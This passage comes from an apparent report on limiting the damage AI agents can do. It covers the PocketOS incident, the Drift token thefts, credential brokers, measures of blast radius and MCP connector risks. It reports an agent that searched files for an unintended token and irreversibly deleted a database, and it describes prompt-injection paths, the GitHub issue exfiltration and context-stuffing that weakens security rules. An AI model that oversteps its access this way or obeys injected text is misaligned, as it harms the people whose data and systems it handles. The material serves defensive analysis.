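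The two cases also differ in how many organizations one mistake could affect. The PocketOS token gave access to one company's account, and the harm spread to the rental firms that depended on that company. The Drift thieves stole tokens for hundreds of companies from one supplier. Each company might have judged its own connection to Drift an acceptable risk without considering that all of them could fail on the same day. Two months later, thieves began using tokens from another supplier, Gainsight. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) puts the number of organizations affected at more than 200.

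### Separating the right to delete from the right to read

Jarmak recommends giving an agent a read-only credential and adding permission to make changes when a task requires it. Suppose an agent must find out why a software release failed. It can already read the logs and settings and check which version is running. If it concludes that the company should return to the previous version, it submits a request that names the service, the version and the expected effect. A person or a separate program approves that one operation and issues a token that expires after the call.

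Jarmak acknowledges that the evidence for this is thin. It consists of two practitioners' accounts, one about the PocketOS incident and the other about agents that made poor decisions because they couldn't see enough. The second account suggests keeping read access fairly broad even when write access is narrow.

If the domain token had not had permission to delete volumes, PocketOS would have kept its database. Restricting only the credentials meant for the agent would not have been enough, because the agent looked for a different credential.

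Backups need a stricter rule. Jarmak argues that no credential an agent can obtain should be able to delete them, overwrite them or shorten how long the company keeps them. A company can keep its backups in a separate account that has its own administrators, and still let the agent check when the last backup ran. The company must also prevent the agent from gaining access indirectly, such as through permission to edit the access rules or an administrator's token left in a file. PocketOS's agent found its token by searching files, so it might have found a backup password the same way.

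To check the separation, someone should try the forbidden deletion with the agent's normal credential and confirm that the service refuses it. They should then use the temporary credential to confirm that the approved change works and that similar destructive changes still fail. Either test alone can miss a mistake, and both need repeating whenever the permissions change.

Railway also now delays deletions made through its API, which used to take effect at once. Users have 48 hours to undo them, as they already did in the dashboard, and Railway delays the deletion of backups too. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, so the delay would have been more than enough. It would help less if an agent quietly deleted a folder Nora opens once a year, because she might not notice within 48 hours.

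None of this would have stopped the Drift thieves, who only needed to read data. They would have stolen less if the tokens had covered fewer records. Dynatrace lost only names and company details because it didn't keep support cases in Salesforce.

### Shorter lifetimes

The PocketOS token had no early expiry date. If it had expired an hour after someone finished changing the domains, it would have been useless by the time the agent found it. But an early expiry wouldn't have helped if the agent had found the token within that hour, since the agent needed only nine seconds to delete the database.

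Short lifetimes for access tokens offer limited protection to a service like Drift, which also needs refresh tokens to keep its connections running. OAuth often pairs an access token, which opens the account and may expire within hours, with a longer-lived refresh token, which lets the program get new access tokens without asking the user again. The thieves took both kinds from Drift, so shortening the life of the access tokens alone would have changed very little.

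Cloudflare now replaces the secrets for its connected services every week. About four and a half days passed between the thieves' first login to Cloudflare's account and the bulk copying of the cases, so a weekly replacement at a random time would have had roughly a 65% chance (4.5/7) of cutting them off before the bulk copy, assuming they couldn't steal the new token from Drift. Thieves who expected the change could also have skipped the preparation and copied everything on the first day.

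### One token per customer and task

When each customer has a separate token, a token stolen from one can't open another's account. The Drift email tokens worked this way. According to Google, they gave access only to accounts connected to Drift, not to others in the same company. But separate tokens protect customers from a mass theft only if the supplier also stores them separately. The Drift thieves took so many tokens at once that the limits on each one did little to reduce the damage.

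Suppliers could encrypt each customer's tokens with a different key and let the part of the system that handles one customer use only that customer's key. A thief who broke into that part would get only that customer's tokens, but one who took over the key management system could still get every customer's tokens.

Separate tokens for separate tasks would have protected PocketOS better, if Railway offered a token that could only change domains. Railway's newer connection for AI tools lets a user choose which projects the tool can reach and gives it only short-lived tokens. An agent can still misuse a permitted tool, so Abdelwahab's claim that the connection's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong. The connection also doesn't remove old tokens from a programmer's disk.

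### Keeping the credential with a broker

A credential broker is a program outside the agent's environment that holds the credentials and adds them to requests. To read Nora's calendar, her assistant sends the broker a request with no token. The broker checks that the assistant is allowed to make this kind of request, attaches Nora's token and forwards the request to the calendar service. It records the request and passes the answer back. The assistant receives her appointments but never has the token, so it can't leak the token or use it for something else.

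Anthropic recommends this design for agents that need strong protection but also describes its weaknesses. A broker can't read or change an encrypted request without decrypting it first, which takes extra setup. Some programs ignore the setting that sends their traffic through the broker, so the network has to block every other route.

To prevent the PocketOS deletion, a broker would have had to read the body of each request, because Railway's API receives every operation at the same web address and only the body names the operation. A broker that checked only addresses would have treated the deletion like a change of domain. The broker would also have had to reject any credential that the agent supplied itself, as the proxy that checks Cowork's session token does. Otherwise, the agent could still have used the token it found.

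A broker with those checks would very probably have saved the PocketOS database, but it would not have stopped an agent from misusing an operation the broker permits.

The main drawback of this design, as the Drift thefts show, is that anyone who breaks into the broker can use every credential it holds. Anthropic considers it an advantage that a broker keeps credentials in one secure place instead of giving them to each agent. Drift also held its customers' credentials in one place, and thieves got in. A company that runs a broker for its own agents does have fewer credentials to lose than a supplier that serves hundreds of companies.

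It therefore also matters whether a stolen token works from elsewhere. When the thieves tried one of Okta's tokens, Salesforce refused it because the request came from a network address that Okta had not approved. Sender-constrained tokens can achieve a similar result with a cryptographic key. Okta sells identity software and has an interest in promoting such controls, but its logs of the failed attempts are good evidence that the address limit worked. Address limits might have failed if the thieves had sent their requests from inside Drift's own systems, and Okta says many services don't offer them. The limits would probably not have helped PocketOS, where the agent used the token from a computer the company had chosen for the work.

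### Fast revocation

Revoking a token makes it useless before it expires. This couldn't have saved the PocketOS database, because the deletion took nine seconds and nobody can react that fast. In the Drift case, revoking the token on August 16 would have stopped the thieves from copying Cloudflare's support cases in bulk on August 17, though they had already taken some customer data on August 13.

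The delay came from discovering the theft and working out which tokens it affected. Okta supports two standards that could shorten that delay. One lets services warn each other automatically when an account or token seems compromised, and the other gives them a common way to revoke tokens. With both in place, someone would still have had to notice the theft, but a warning about Drift could then have cut off access to Salesforce and email at the same time, instead of about a week apart.

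Revoking a token such as Drift's also leaves any other credentials in the stolen data working. Cloudflare had to write its own tools to search the text of its support cases, and it replaced all 104 API tokens it found. It saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

Most large mail services let Nora disconnect an assistant in her account settings without waiting for the supplier to act, and doing so normally cancels the assistant's tokens. But she would have to know that something was wrong, and Cloudflare, a security company, didn't find out until six days after the thieves had copied its cases.

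## Three ways to put a number on blast radius

Nora can disconnect her assistant when something looks wrong, but she has to decide beforehand what to connect. To decide well, she would need to know how much removing a permission shrinks the blast radius. Several 2026 papers offer ways to calculate blast radius, but they use the term for different quantities.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, measures blast radius as a weighted sum of the data stolen, files changed and privileges gained. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) defines it as a distance between two actions, based on where their resources sit in an organization's hierarchy and how sensitive those resources are. Reading a file and deleting it are zero distance apart because both involve the same file, and the paper warns that the distance doesn't measure severity. *PRISM* (2026), which describes a system for trimming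 agents' permissions, reports a significantly lower blast radius than Progent's, but this result means little unless the reader knows which quantity it refers to.

Of the three proposals below, one ranks how far an attack got, one gives each agent a budget, and one estimates the average loss. None deals specifically with personal data, so this section also covers a method European authorities developed for judging data breaches.

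### The furthest level an attack reaches

A data agent answers questions about a company's databases by writing and running its own queries and code. *Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them. In one example, an outsider adds a line to a note in a database, instructing the agent to export the customer contact list. When an employee later asks the agent to reconcile some figures, the agent reads the note and discloses the contacts.

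The researchers made 150 attempts to hijack each of four open-source agents. For each attempt, they recorded the furthest of five levels that any unauthorized effect reached.

| Level | How far the effect reaches | DataInterpreter | DB-GPT | DeepAnalyze and LAMBDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nowhere | 76.0% | 59.3% | 63.3–76.7% |
| 1 | The current response | 6.7% | 10.7% | 3.3–12.7% |
| 2 | The rest of the session | 8.0% | 18.7% | 17.3–19.3% |
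| 3 | The agent's container or sandbox | 0.0% | 11.3% | 0.0% |
| 4 | The host computer, the network, or files outside the workspace | 9.3% | 0.0% | 2.7–4.7% |

At level 2, the agent changes its plan or memory, so its later answers keep following the attacker's instructions. Level 4 attacks can set up scheduled tasks that repeat the attacker's actions indefinitely. DB-GPT runs its code in a container, and no attack on it escaped the container.

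More attempts failed against DataInterpreter than against DB-GPT, but 14 of the 150 against DataInterpreter reached level 4. DataInterpreter looks safer by average level (0.60, compared with 0.82 for DB-GPT), but DB-GPT looks safer by the furthest level reached. The average is the worse guide, because there is no reason to think that going from level 3 to level 4 does as much harm as going from level 0 to level 1. DataInterpreter's many failed attacks are also weak evidence about its defences, because the agent often failed to connect to the database.

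The other two systems, Databricks Genie Code and Google's BigQuery agent, are commercial products whose workings aren't visible enough for anyone to assign levels, so only the attacks' success rates are available. One of 150 hijacking attempts succeeded against Databricks, and 18 of 125 succeeded against BigQuery. Both did much worse when the researchers planted misleading evidence to make the agent report a wrong figure. The two attacks that exploited an agent's trust in one source over another succeeded 80% of the time against Databricks and 84–88% of the time against BigQuery. The five levels don't cover these attacks because Wang and colleagues measured false answers on a separate scale.

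A bigger problem for personal data is that the levels describe technical boundaries, not what the attacker learned. Suppose someone asks an agent for the total tax paid in all regions, then for the total in all regions except North, where only one taxpayer lives. The difference is that person's tax bill. This attack ranks at level 1 because the agent disclosed the secret only in its responses, while an attack that writes a meaningless file outside the workspace ranks at level 4.

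The measured level is also a minimum, because Wang and colleagues fixed their attacks before testing and didn't adapt them to each agent's defences. A better attack might reach further.

### A budget that shrinks with delegation

Agents often hand parts of a job to other agents. If Nora's assistant gives the invoices to one sub-agent and the calendar to another, an attacker might hijack either. In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga (2026) proposes limits that can't grow when one agent delegates to another. Software outside the model enforces them.

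Each resource *r*, such as a document or the ability to send email, has a cost between 0 and 1, written blast(*r*). Each session has a budget, and actions use it up. The maximal blast radius of an agent *p* is:

BR(*p*) = *R*(*p*) ∩ {*r* : blast(*r*) ≤ *β*(*p*) − *u*(*p*)}

Here *R*(*p*) is the set of resources the agent has permission to use, *β*(*p*) is its budget ceiling, and *u*(*p*) is the amount already used. The blast radius therefore contains every permitted resource whose cost fits within the remaining budget.

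Suppose Nora's assistant has a ceiling of 1.0 and has used 0.4, so 0.6 remains. Muruaga's default multiplies the ceiling by 0.7 at each delegation, and a sub-agent inherits what its parent has used, so a sub-agent would have a ceiling of 0.7, with 0.3 remaining. In Muruaga's examples, a calendar entry uses 0.14, which is within what both agents have left. A shared document (0.40) is within only what the assistant has left, and a customer's record (0.72) exceeds both.

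Delegation provably can't enlarge the blast radius. The software gives a sub-agent only resources that its parent already has permission to use. The sub-agent's ceiling can't be higher than its parent's, and its recorded spending can't be lower, so it can't have more budget left. The parent therefore has the permission and the budget to reach any resource that the sub-agent can reach. The same reasoning applies to every further delegation. Muruaga also ran 99 test scenarios with chains of two to eight delegations, and all gave the expected result.

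The proof works for any costs, so it can't show that the costs are sensible. If someone gave the customer's record a cost of 0.2, the sub-agent could reach it, but the theorem would still hold because the assistant could reach it too. If every cost were zero, the budget would exclude nothing and the blast radius would be everything the agent had permission to use.

Muruaga suggests calculating each score as 0.4 × scope + 0.4 × irreversibility + 0.2 × sensitivity, with each factor between 0 and 1. Scope is the share of people and systems affected. Sensitivity can add at most 0.2, so a message containing Nora's sister's test results can score at most 0.2 higher than a dull message with the same scope and irreversibility. That may suit a company worried about outages, but it seems too little for a private inbox.

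The blast radius also depends on how the resources are divided up, because the formula compares each resource separately with the remaining budget. With 0.6 left, every entry in Nora's calendar is in the blast radius, even though the assistant has only enough budget to change four of them. Conversely, if her whole mail archive counts as one resource, stealing eleven years of mail uses no more of the budget than reading one message.

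The theorem also compares each agent only with its own parent. Suppose the assistant has 0.6 left and starts two sub-agents without lowering their ceilings. If the software tracked their spending separately, each could spend 0.6, for a total of 1.2, without violating the theorem. A shared running total would prevent this within a session, but a new session starts with a new budget. In Muruaga's tests, an attack succeeded by reading data in one session and sending it in another, which the paper acknowledges as a limitation.

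### Probability, severity and reach

Banks estimate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the probability that the borrower defaults, the share of the debt the bank won't recover, and the amount owed. Two economists at the US Federal Reserve adapt this to agents. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, propose:

expected harm ≈ probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius

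Blast radius here means the number of records, accounts or dollars an action can reach. Severity is the size of the harm multiplied by 1 − *ψ*, where *ψ* is the chance of detecting the harm in time multiplied by the chance of repairing it once detected. If Nora has an 80% chance of noticing a false payment in time and then a 50% chance of getting the money back, *ψ* is 0.4, and her expected loss is 60% of the amount.

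The probability of at least one harmful action in *T* steps is 1 − (1 − *h*)ᵀ, where *h* is the chance of a harmful action at each step. This is the same formula as for repeated attacks, with steps in place of attempts. For *h* = 0.001, the probability rises from 9.5% over 100 steps to 18.1% over 200 and 63.2% over 1,000.

Nagaraj and Lee write that when *h* is small, doubling the number of steps raises this probability "super-linearly", or more than twofold, but their own formula contradicts this. If the probability over *T* steps is *p*, the probability over 2*T* steps is 2*p* − *p*², which is less than 2*p*. In the example, doubling the steps raises the probability from 9.5% to 18.1%, which is less than twice 9.5% (19.0%). Each extra step adds slightly less than the one before, because the formula gives the probability of at least one harmful action, not the expected number. For small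 *h*, the growth is close to linear at first, but it is never faster than linear.

The risk could still grow faster than the number of steps if *h* rises during a session, and an experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that it might. They filled agents' contexts with harmless requests until the security rules had less influence, then asked for something forbidden. This worked in up to 64% of attempts on the open-source agents. If *h* were 0.001 for the first 100 steps and 0.003 for the next 100, the probability over all 200 would be about 33%, more than three times the 9.5% for the first 100. Modeling this requires a separate estimate of *h* for each stage of a session.

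### Scoring the data itself

None of these three formulas requires anyone to consider what a leak would do to the person concerned. ENISA's *Recommendations for a methodology of the assessment of severity* (2013) does. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, developed the method with the Greek and German data protection authorities, to help organizations decide whom to tell about a breach. The formula is:

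severity = data type × ease of identification + circumstances

The data type scores from 1 to 4. Contact details normally score 1, habits and movements 2, financial data 3, and health or political views 4, but the context can change any of these. A list of names and phone numbers scores 1 if it comes from a supermarket and 3 if it comes from a pharmacy for people with diabetes. Ease of identification ranges from 0.25, when matching the data to a person would be extremely difficult, to 1, when the data identifies the person directly. The circumstances can add as much as 0.5 each for disclosure, alteration and loss of the data, and malicious intent adds another 0.5. A total below 2 is low, 2 to just under 3 is medium, 3 to just under 4 is high, and 4 or more is very high.

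Muse's disclosure of Robb's address would score 1 × 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, which is low, because contact details that identified him went to one known recipient. If Robb had been hiding from a violent former partner, the data type would score 4 and the total would be 4.25, which is very high, even though Muse would have sent the same message.

ENISA published the method as a non-binding working document in December 2013, more than four years before the GDPR took effect. Others have since adapted it. The law firm DLA Piper used the formula as the starting point for a breach assessment tool that it updated for the GDPR. An advisory method from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, uses the same three factors but adds all three instead of multiplying the first two.

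That change matters most for data that is sensitive but hard to link to anyone. With ENISA's scores, coded medical results that almost nobody could trace to a patient get 4 × 0.25 = 1 under multiplication and 4 + 0.25 = 4.25 under addition, before counting the circumstances of the breach. The two formulas therefore need different thresholds, and a severity score is hard to interpret without knowing which formula produced it.

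ENISA's score also doesn't depend on how many people are affected, so a leak of one person's tax returns gets the same score as a leak of a million people's. Leaks that affect more than 100 people do get a separate flag.

### Nora's assistant with one permission fewer

Suppose Nora will remove one of her assistant's permissions, either sending email or making payments. For simplicity, assume that her archive holds 40,000 messages and that the assistant can't delete mail, browse the web or send calendar invitations. The bank limits payments to €300 a day, and the session lasts 100 steps with *h* = 0.001. Assume also that a hijacker would use everything the assistant can reach.

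An unauthorized email and an unauthorized payment both rank at level 4 of the five levels, because each affects something outside the assistant's own environment. This ranking takes some interpretation, since Wang and colleagues wrote the levels for agents that run code on a company's computers.

In Muruaga's formula, the mail archive and the documents folder can each have the sample cost of a customer's record, 0.72. The sample costs are 0.78 for sending email and 0.14 for a calendar entry. A payment might be assigned a cost of 0.30, assuming a scope of 0.1, irreversibility of 0.5 and sensitivity of 0.3. The assistant needs a budget of at least 1.5 to read a message and answer it (0.72 + 0.78), so the ceiling is set at 1.5.

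Nagaraj and Lee see no defensible way to convert leaked records into money, so the expected harm has to stay in two units. With full access, the expected leak is 9.5% × 40,000, or about 3,800 messages, with no reduction for recovery because a leaked message can't be taken back. The expected loss from payments is 9.5% × 60% × €300, or about €17.

Under ENISA's method, the worst breach with full access is the theft of many years of tax returns. It scores 4 for data type, multiplied by 1 for identification, plus 0.5 for disclosure to an unknown number of people and 0.5 for malice, for a total of 5.0. Without email access, the worst breach is a hijacker wiping the calendar, which scores 2 × 1 + 0.5 = 2.5 if a backup exists.

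| Permissions | Furthest level | Resources in the maximal blast radius | Expected harm per session | Worst breach (ENISA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | 4 | Archive, folder, calendar, sending, payments | 3,800 messages and €17 | 5.0, very high |
| No sending | 4 | Archive, folder, calendar, payments | No messages and €17 | 2.5, medium |
| No payments | 4 | Archive, folder, calendar, sending | 3,800 messages and no money | 5.0, very high |

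The five levels show no benefit from either change, because the assistant can still affect the outside world by the other route. Muruaga's formula shows that both changes help but can't rank them, since neither set of resources contains the other. Xu found the same problem with Microsoft's permissions. Expected harm favours removing email if Nora puts the harm from a leaked message at more than about half a cent, which she surely does. ENISA's score favours removing email without any such valuation, but only because the score ignores stolen money.

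Removing email also makes the archive much less dangerous, since the data can no longer get out, but Muruaga's formula still assigns the archive 0.72. The budget doesn't help either, because reading one client's message and replying uses 0.72 + 0.78 = 1.5, the same as reading the whole archive and sending it to a stranger.

Like elastic least privilege, Muruaga's scheme therefore forbids certain combinations of actions, such as reading confidential data and then sending something outside. With a complete list of forbidden combinations, none of the 544 data theft attacks in one benchmark succeeded, but 39.9% did after Muruaga removed a single combination from the list. Nora's assistant would need an exception to answer her clients, and that exception would also allow the theft.

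Measures can disagree in the same way within a single experiment. In *HARP*, Rahman, Mahfuz and colleagues (2026) attacked a simulated finance system of seven agents and measured how much harm spread beyond the point of attack. Corrupting a single agent spread harm the most relative to the original error. Corrupting the agents' shared information succeeded most often, and attacks that persisted over time did the most damage. A developer who defended only against the attack with the highest success rate would leave the system open to the most damaging one.

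### Worst case and average

No session leaks the expected 3,800 messages. About nine in ten leak nothing, and the rest leak all 40,000. An average is useful when losses are small and frequent enough to even out, as with small billing errors, but a single leak would expose Nora's entire archive.

Nagaraj and Lee show that an average loss can obscure rare, much larger losses. They simulated 500,000 sessions of a customer service agent that could move money, using invented but plausible numbers. The average loss was $1,775 per session. One session in a hundred lost more than about $17,000, and the average loss in that worst 1% was about $166,000. Those sessions caused about 94% of all the losses.

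This affects where a company should set a limit. Suppose it decides that no more than one session in a hundred may lose over $2,500. In the simulation, adding controls eventually met that limit, but the average loss in the worst 1% of sessions never fell below $2,500. The remaining losses came mostly from rare, irreversible transfers of around $80,000.

Multiplying separate averages for probability, severity and blast radius also gives the wrong expected harm, because it treats the three factors as independent. An attack makes harmful actions more likely and harder to detect, and extends their reach, all at once. In the simulation, multiplying the averages gave $838, less than half the true average.

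### Disclosure and recoverable deletion

Expected harm uses *ψ* to distinguish a theft from a deletion. If a good backup makes recovery almost certain, a deletion has a severity close to zero, while a disclosure keeps its full severity.

ENISA's formula gives similar scores to a recoverable deletion and a public leak. Suppose an assistant accidentally deletes Nora's tax returns and she has a backup. The score is 4 × 1 + 0 = 4.0. If it accidentally publishes them, the score is 4.5. Both count as very high, although restoring a backup might take her ten minutes and the publication could expose her to fraud for years. ENISA proposes letting an organization report a different level if it explains why, which would be reasonable here.

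Nagaraj and Lee go further and argue that only prevention works against irreversible harm. They prove that no amount of review or repair can make an agent acceptable if it can still take a sufficiently damaging irreversible action. But they assume that review can't intercept such an action, so the conclusion about review follows from the assumption. In their simulation, a reviewer blocked 90% of the harmful actions that came up for review, including irreversible transfers. If Nora reads every email before the assistant sends it, she can stop a disclosure, at least until she starts approving emails by habit.

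Their conclusion about repair holds without that assumption, because no repair can undo a disclosure, as the Drift thefts showed.

### The same assistant in a million accounts

Suppose a million people use the same assistant, and each has a 0.1% chance of losing their archive this year. On average, a thousand people lose their archives. If the failures are independent, the actual number will almost certainly be between 900 and 1,100. If they all depend on one flaw in the shared model or software, there is a 99.9% chance that nobody loses anything and a 0.1% chance that everyone does. The expected harm is the same in both cases, but regulators and insurers would treat them differently.

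Nagaraj and Lee simulated a milder version. They calculated how much money a company would have to set aside per agent to cover recoverable losses at the 99% level. The amount was $2,245 for a single agent. It fell to $153 each for 256 independent agents, because their losses rarely coincided, but only to $782 each for 256 agents that shared a model. The exact figures depend on the assumed strength of the link between failures, but any link of this kind makes large losses more likely.

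Limits for individual users don't solve this. A limit of €300 a day protects Nora reasonably well, but across a million users it allows losses of up to €300 million a day. Only the banks or the company that runs the assistant can see the total and stop payments when it rises abnormally.

Small risks also add up over many sessions. In the simulation, even the fullest review left about a 0.066% chance per session of an irreversible transfer, which means about 660 such transfers a year at a million sessions a year.

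### Rates that attackers can change

Attackers study an agent's defences, so a value of *h* from earlier tests may be far too low. A bank, by contrast, can learn something about next year's defaults from last year's, because borrowers don't try to prove the bank's estimate wrong.

In the simulation, an agent under ordinary conditions had a 0.4% chance of a harmful financial action at each step, or about 4.7% over a 12-step session. During an attack, the chance rose to 18% per step, or 91% over the session. The chance of recovering from a harmful action fell from 85% to 25%, and the reach of such an action grew by a factor of 2.5. With these values, the formula puts the expected harm from recoverable actions about 240 times as high, an increase that a company could not have seen in records of ordinary sessions alone.

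The rate of overeager actions may be steadier, since nobody is trying to raise it. It can still change when a company updates the model or gives it new kinds of work, so the company needs to measure it regularly too.

### Which numbers can serve as limits

A number works as a design limit only if software can enforce it without knowing how often attacks succeed. Of the four measures, only Muruaga's maximal blast radius qualifies. Its list of permitted resources applies no matter what the attacker does, and the budget can tighten the limit further if someone has set the costs carefully. When losses are repairable, expected harm can help Nora choose between settings, such as whether small payments should need her confirmation. The five levels are useful only for comparing systems that have faced the same attacks.

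ENISA's score applies to a breach that has already happened, but it could help a developer set better weights for private data. For example, software could refuse to send anything out once a session has opened data that scores 3 or more for type and identification together. Nora's tax returns would trigger the rule, but her calendar normally wouldn't. As financial data, invoices would trigger it too, so the assistant couldn't pay an invoice and email a confirmation in the same session. ENISA warns that it chose the scores for its own formula, not as a general ranking of data, so a developer would have to check them against actual cases.

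Any such limit also needs a time period. Jarmak counts everything that a mistake can reach before the agent needs a new authorization, and that period could be an hour or several months. The bank's limit caps Nora's losses at €300 a day, but if she goes on holiday for two weeks without checking her account, a hijacked assistant could spend €4,200. If she wants to lose no more than €300 while she is away, the bank has to stop payments at that total until she approves more.

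## The Model Context Protocol: what each added connection does to the bound

Any limit on what Nora could lose assumes a particular set of connected services. If she connects another one, her assistant gains access to that service's data and new ways to combine it with everything else. Many agents now add services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which lets users connect a new one in a few clicks.

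### One agent, many services

Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024 as an open standard. It lets a developer write one program for a service, called a server, that any agent following the standard can use. Without a standard, developers have to write separate code for each pairing of an agent and a service. The server sends the agent's app a list of tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and the format of its inputs. The app adds these to the document the model reads. Local servers run on the user's computer, while the app reaches remote servers over the internet.

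Each service still checks its own token, so the agent can do everything that any of its tokens allows. It can also move data between services in ways that no single service offers. Nora's bookkeeping program can't publish anything, and her website can't see her accounts, but an agent connected to both can copy figures from her accounts to her website. Each service would receive a valid request. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, calls this parasitic tool chaining.

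They also describe combining sources that each reveal little to derive private facts. Nora's calendar might show only "appointment, 9:30", and her bank statement only a payment to a company she has never mentioned. Together, the two could reveal which clinic she visits and when.

A malicious server can also use its tool descriptions to influence how the agent uses another server's tools, because the model reads all the descriptions together and MCP doesn't check their wording.

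### Counting the paths

To steal data from a connected agent, an attacker needs an untrusted input to plant instructions in, a private source to take data from and an outbound channel to send it through. Willison calls this combination the lethal trifecta. Each set of one input, one source and one channel is a separate path, so an agent with *a* private sources, *b* untrusted inputs and *c* outbound channels has *a* × *b* × *c* paths.

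Suppose Nora's assistant starts without access to her mail. It can read three private sources (her documents, her bookkeeping program and her bank statements) and two untrusted inputs (the enquiry form on her website and a job board). It can send data out through two channels (a file-transfer site and her website), so there are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 paths.

Then she connects her mail, which contains private data, accepts messages from strangers and can send data out. The count becomes 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 paths. Of the 24 new paths, only one uses mail for all three steps. The other 23 combine mail with something she had already connected, so a security review of the mail connector alone would miss them. If she let the assistant read mail but not send it, the count would be 24.

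The number of paths overstates the danger in several ways. An attacker needs only one path, so going from none to one matters a great deal, but going from 12 to 36 doesn't triple the expected harm. The paths also don't fail independently, because one successful injection through the enquiry form may open every private source at once. Some paths are barely usable, for instance if the job board accepts posts only from agencies it has vetted. Software can block others, for example by tracking information flow and stopping private data from reaching an unapproved recipient.

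The bound can also be too low because it leaves out harm that involves no leak, such as a false payment. It depends, too, on classifying each service correctly. Anyone who pays Nora can write a reference that appears on her bank statement, so the statement is an untrusted input as well as a private source. Counting it as both raises the original count from 12 paths to 18.

### The GitHub demonstration

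A single connector can expose an agent to planted instructions, give it access to private data, and let it disclose that data. GitHub projects, called repositories, can be public or private, and anyone can report a problem in a public one by posting an issue. In a 2025 demonstration, instructions in a public issue led an agent to fetch data from the owner's private repositories and disclose it. Shen and colleagues describe the planted text as a malicious file, but the attack followed the same steps.

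Ordinary sandboxing did not help, because the agent already had the access that the attacker wanted. The connector worked as intended. The owner's permission covered both the public repository, where strangers can write, and the private ones. A token limited to the public repository would have prevented the attacker from reaching the private ones.

Reviewing a connector's code wouldn't have revealed this problem. Anthropic makes the same point about a GitHub connector that passes every malware check and then loads a poisoned project description into the model's context.

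### How well remote servers check who is calling

A connection can also expose an account to people who never interact with the agent. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used two search engines for internet-connected systems to find 28,715 possible MCP servers. They sent each one the protocol's opening message, and 7,973 responded correctly. They checked 100 of these by hand, and 99 were MCP servers.

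Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (40.55%) let anyone use their tools without authentication. Another 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth, and 2,312 (29.00%) used a fixed token or key. Most of the open servers that the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. But one, which a company had meant to keep internal, gave anyone who connected access to more than 5,000 records with customers' names, email addresses, phone numbers and home addresses.

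The researchers then looked for flaws in how the OAuth servers handled logins. They needed servers that let new programs register automatically, and 1,118 did. They removed duplicates and servers they couldn't test, which left 119, and found at least one flaw in every one.

| Flaw | Servers affected | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can register a program with any return address | 114 (95.8%) | An attacker can have a victim's login code sent to the attacker's own site |
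| The server accepts logins without a strong PKCE check | 81 (68.1%) | Someone who intercepts a login code may be able to use it |
| The consent page doesn't show the return address | 72 (60.5%) | The user can't see that the code is going to the wrong place |
| The server doesn't check the return address strictly | 28 (23.5%) | An attacker can change where the code goes |
| The server accepts programs that never registered | 12 (10.1%) | An attacker's program can pose as a familiar one |

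PKCE ties a login code to the program that started the login. The four remaining flaws each affected 3 to 12 servers. Zhou and colleagues report 325 flaws in total, but their counts for the individual types add up to 335.

To exploit the most common flaw, an attacker registers a program whose return address is the attacker's website, then sends Nora a link to the real login page. If she signs in and approves, the server sends a code to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token and can then use whatever the server lets her use. The attack requires a click from Nora but no prompt injection, and it doesn't involve her agent's permissions or sandbox.

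The 119 servers are only about 5% of those that used OAuth, and they are probably less secure than average. The researchers had to exclude 316 servers because strict company access controls blocked them, and those companies' servers may well have fewer flaws. The 95.8% applies only to servers that allow automatic registration. The researchers stopped short of taking over any real user's account, though the flaws they reported to vendors led to nine entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

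This is partly because the standard changed so fast. The first version of MCP required no authentication, and OAuth became the required framework for remote logins only in March 2025. Many developers seem to have implemented just enough to make connections work.

In 81 of the 119 cases, the MCP server also connected to another company's service on the user's behalf. Such a server is in the same position as Drift was before thieves stole its tokens. Each connection adds a supplier whose security Nora can't inspect.

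A malicious server can also harm the user's computer. Shen and colleagues cite a 2025 flaw in mcp-remote, a program that connects local apps to remote servers. A malicious server could make the program run commands on the user's computer by sending it a specially written address during login.

### How a bound loosens over time

People often extend an agent's authority before they can check how the agent uses it. In October, *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reported a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in which 70% said they let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. Although 84% said they had visibility into how AI systems reach data, only 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes. About a quarter had found an agent connecting to a system without security approval.

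These are people's own reports about their employers, and "AI" may cover quite different systems. The article's commentary comes from Raghu Nandakumara, a vice-president at Illumio, which sells software for containing breaches and so benefits if readers want tighter limits. Nandakumara's explanation is still plausible. Companies find it hard to say what a new agent should be allowed to do, so they plan to restrict it once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes".

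The bound can also loosen even if the user adds no connections, because the operator of a remote server can change what a tool does at any time after the user approves it. Anthropic continually reviews the connectors in its own directory and advises people to treat any others as untrusted and try them on fake data first. An app could store a copy of each tool's description and ask the user to approve the tool again whenever the description changes. This would not detect a change in the tool's behaviour if its description stayed the same.

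Memory carries an injection from one session to the next. Anthropic warns that instructions planted in an agent's notes or project files are loaded again every time the agent starts. Fei and colleagues add that some agent programs load an editable project file as if the user had written it. Memory counts as both a private source and an untrusted input, so adding it to Nora's assistant raises the number of paths from 36 to 5 × 4 × 3 = 60. A path can also now start in one session and finish in another.

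Sub-agents can reduce or increase the risk from injections. A sub-agent that reads a suspicious web page and returns only a date and a price keeps the page's text away from the main agent. But if the main agent trusts the sub-agent's report more than it would trust the page, an injection carries more weight when it arrives in that report. Bounded delegation doesn't prevent this, because it limits what the sub-agent can do, not how much the main agent trusts its report. Anthropic gives no measurements for this or for memory. The leak from the job applicants' database, where each agent had its own CaMeL protection, shows that the sub-agent problem can occur even in a carefully designed system.

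### How a summary changes permissions

The evidence about the summaries that replace long conversations is better. Fei and colleagues also tested attacks other than the forged rent notice on Progent, which uses a model to write the list of permitted actions.

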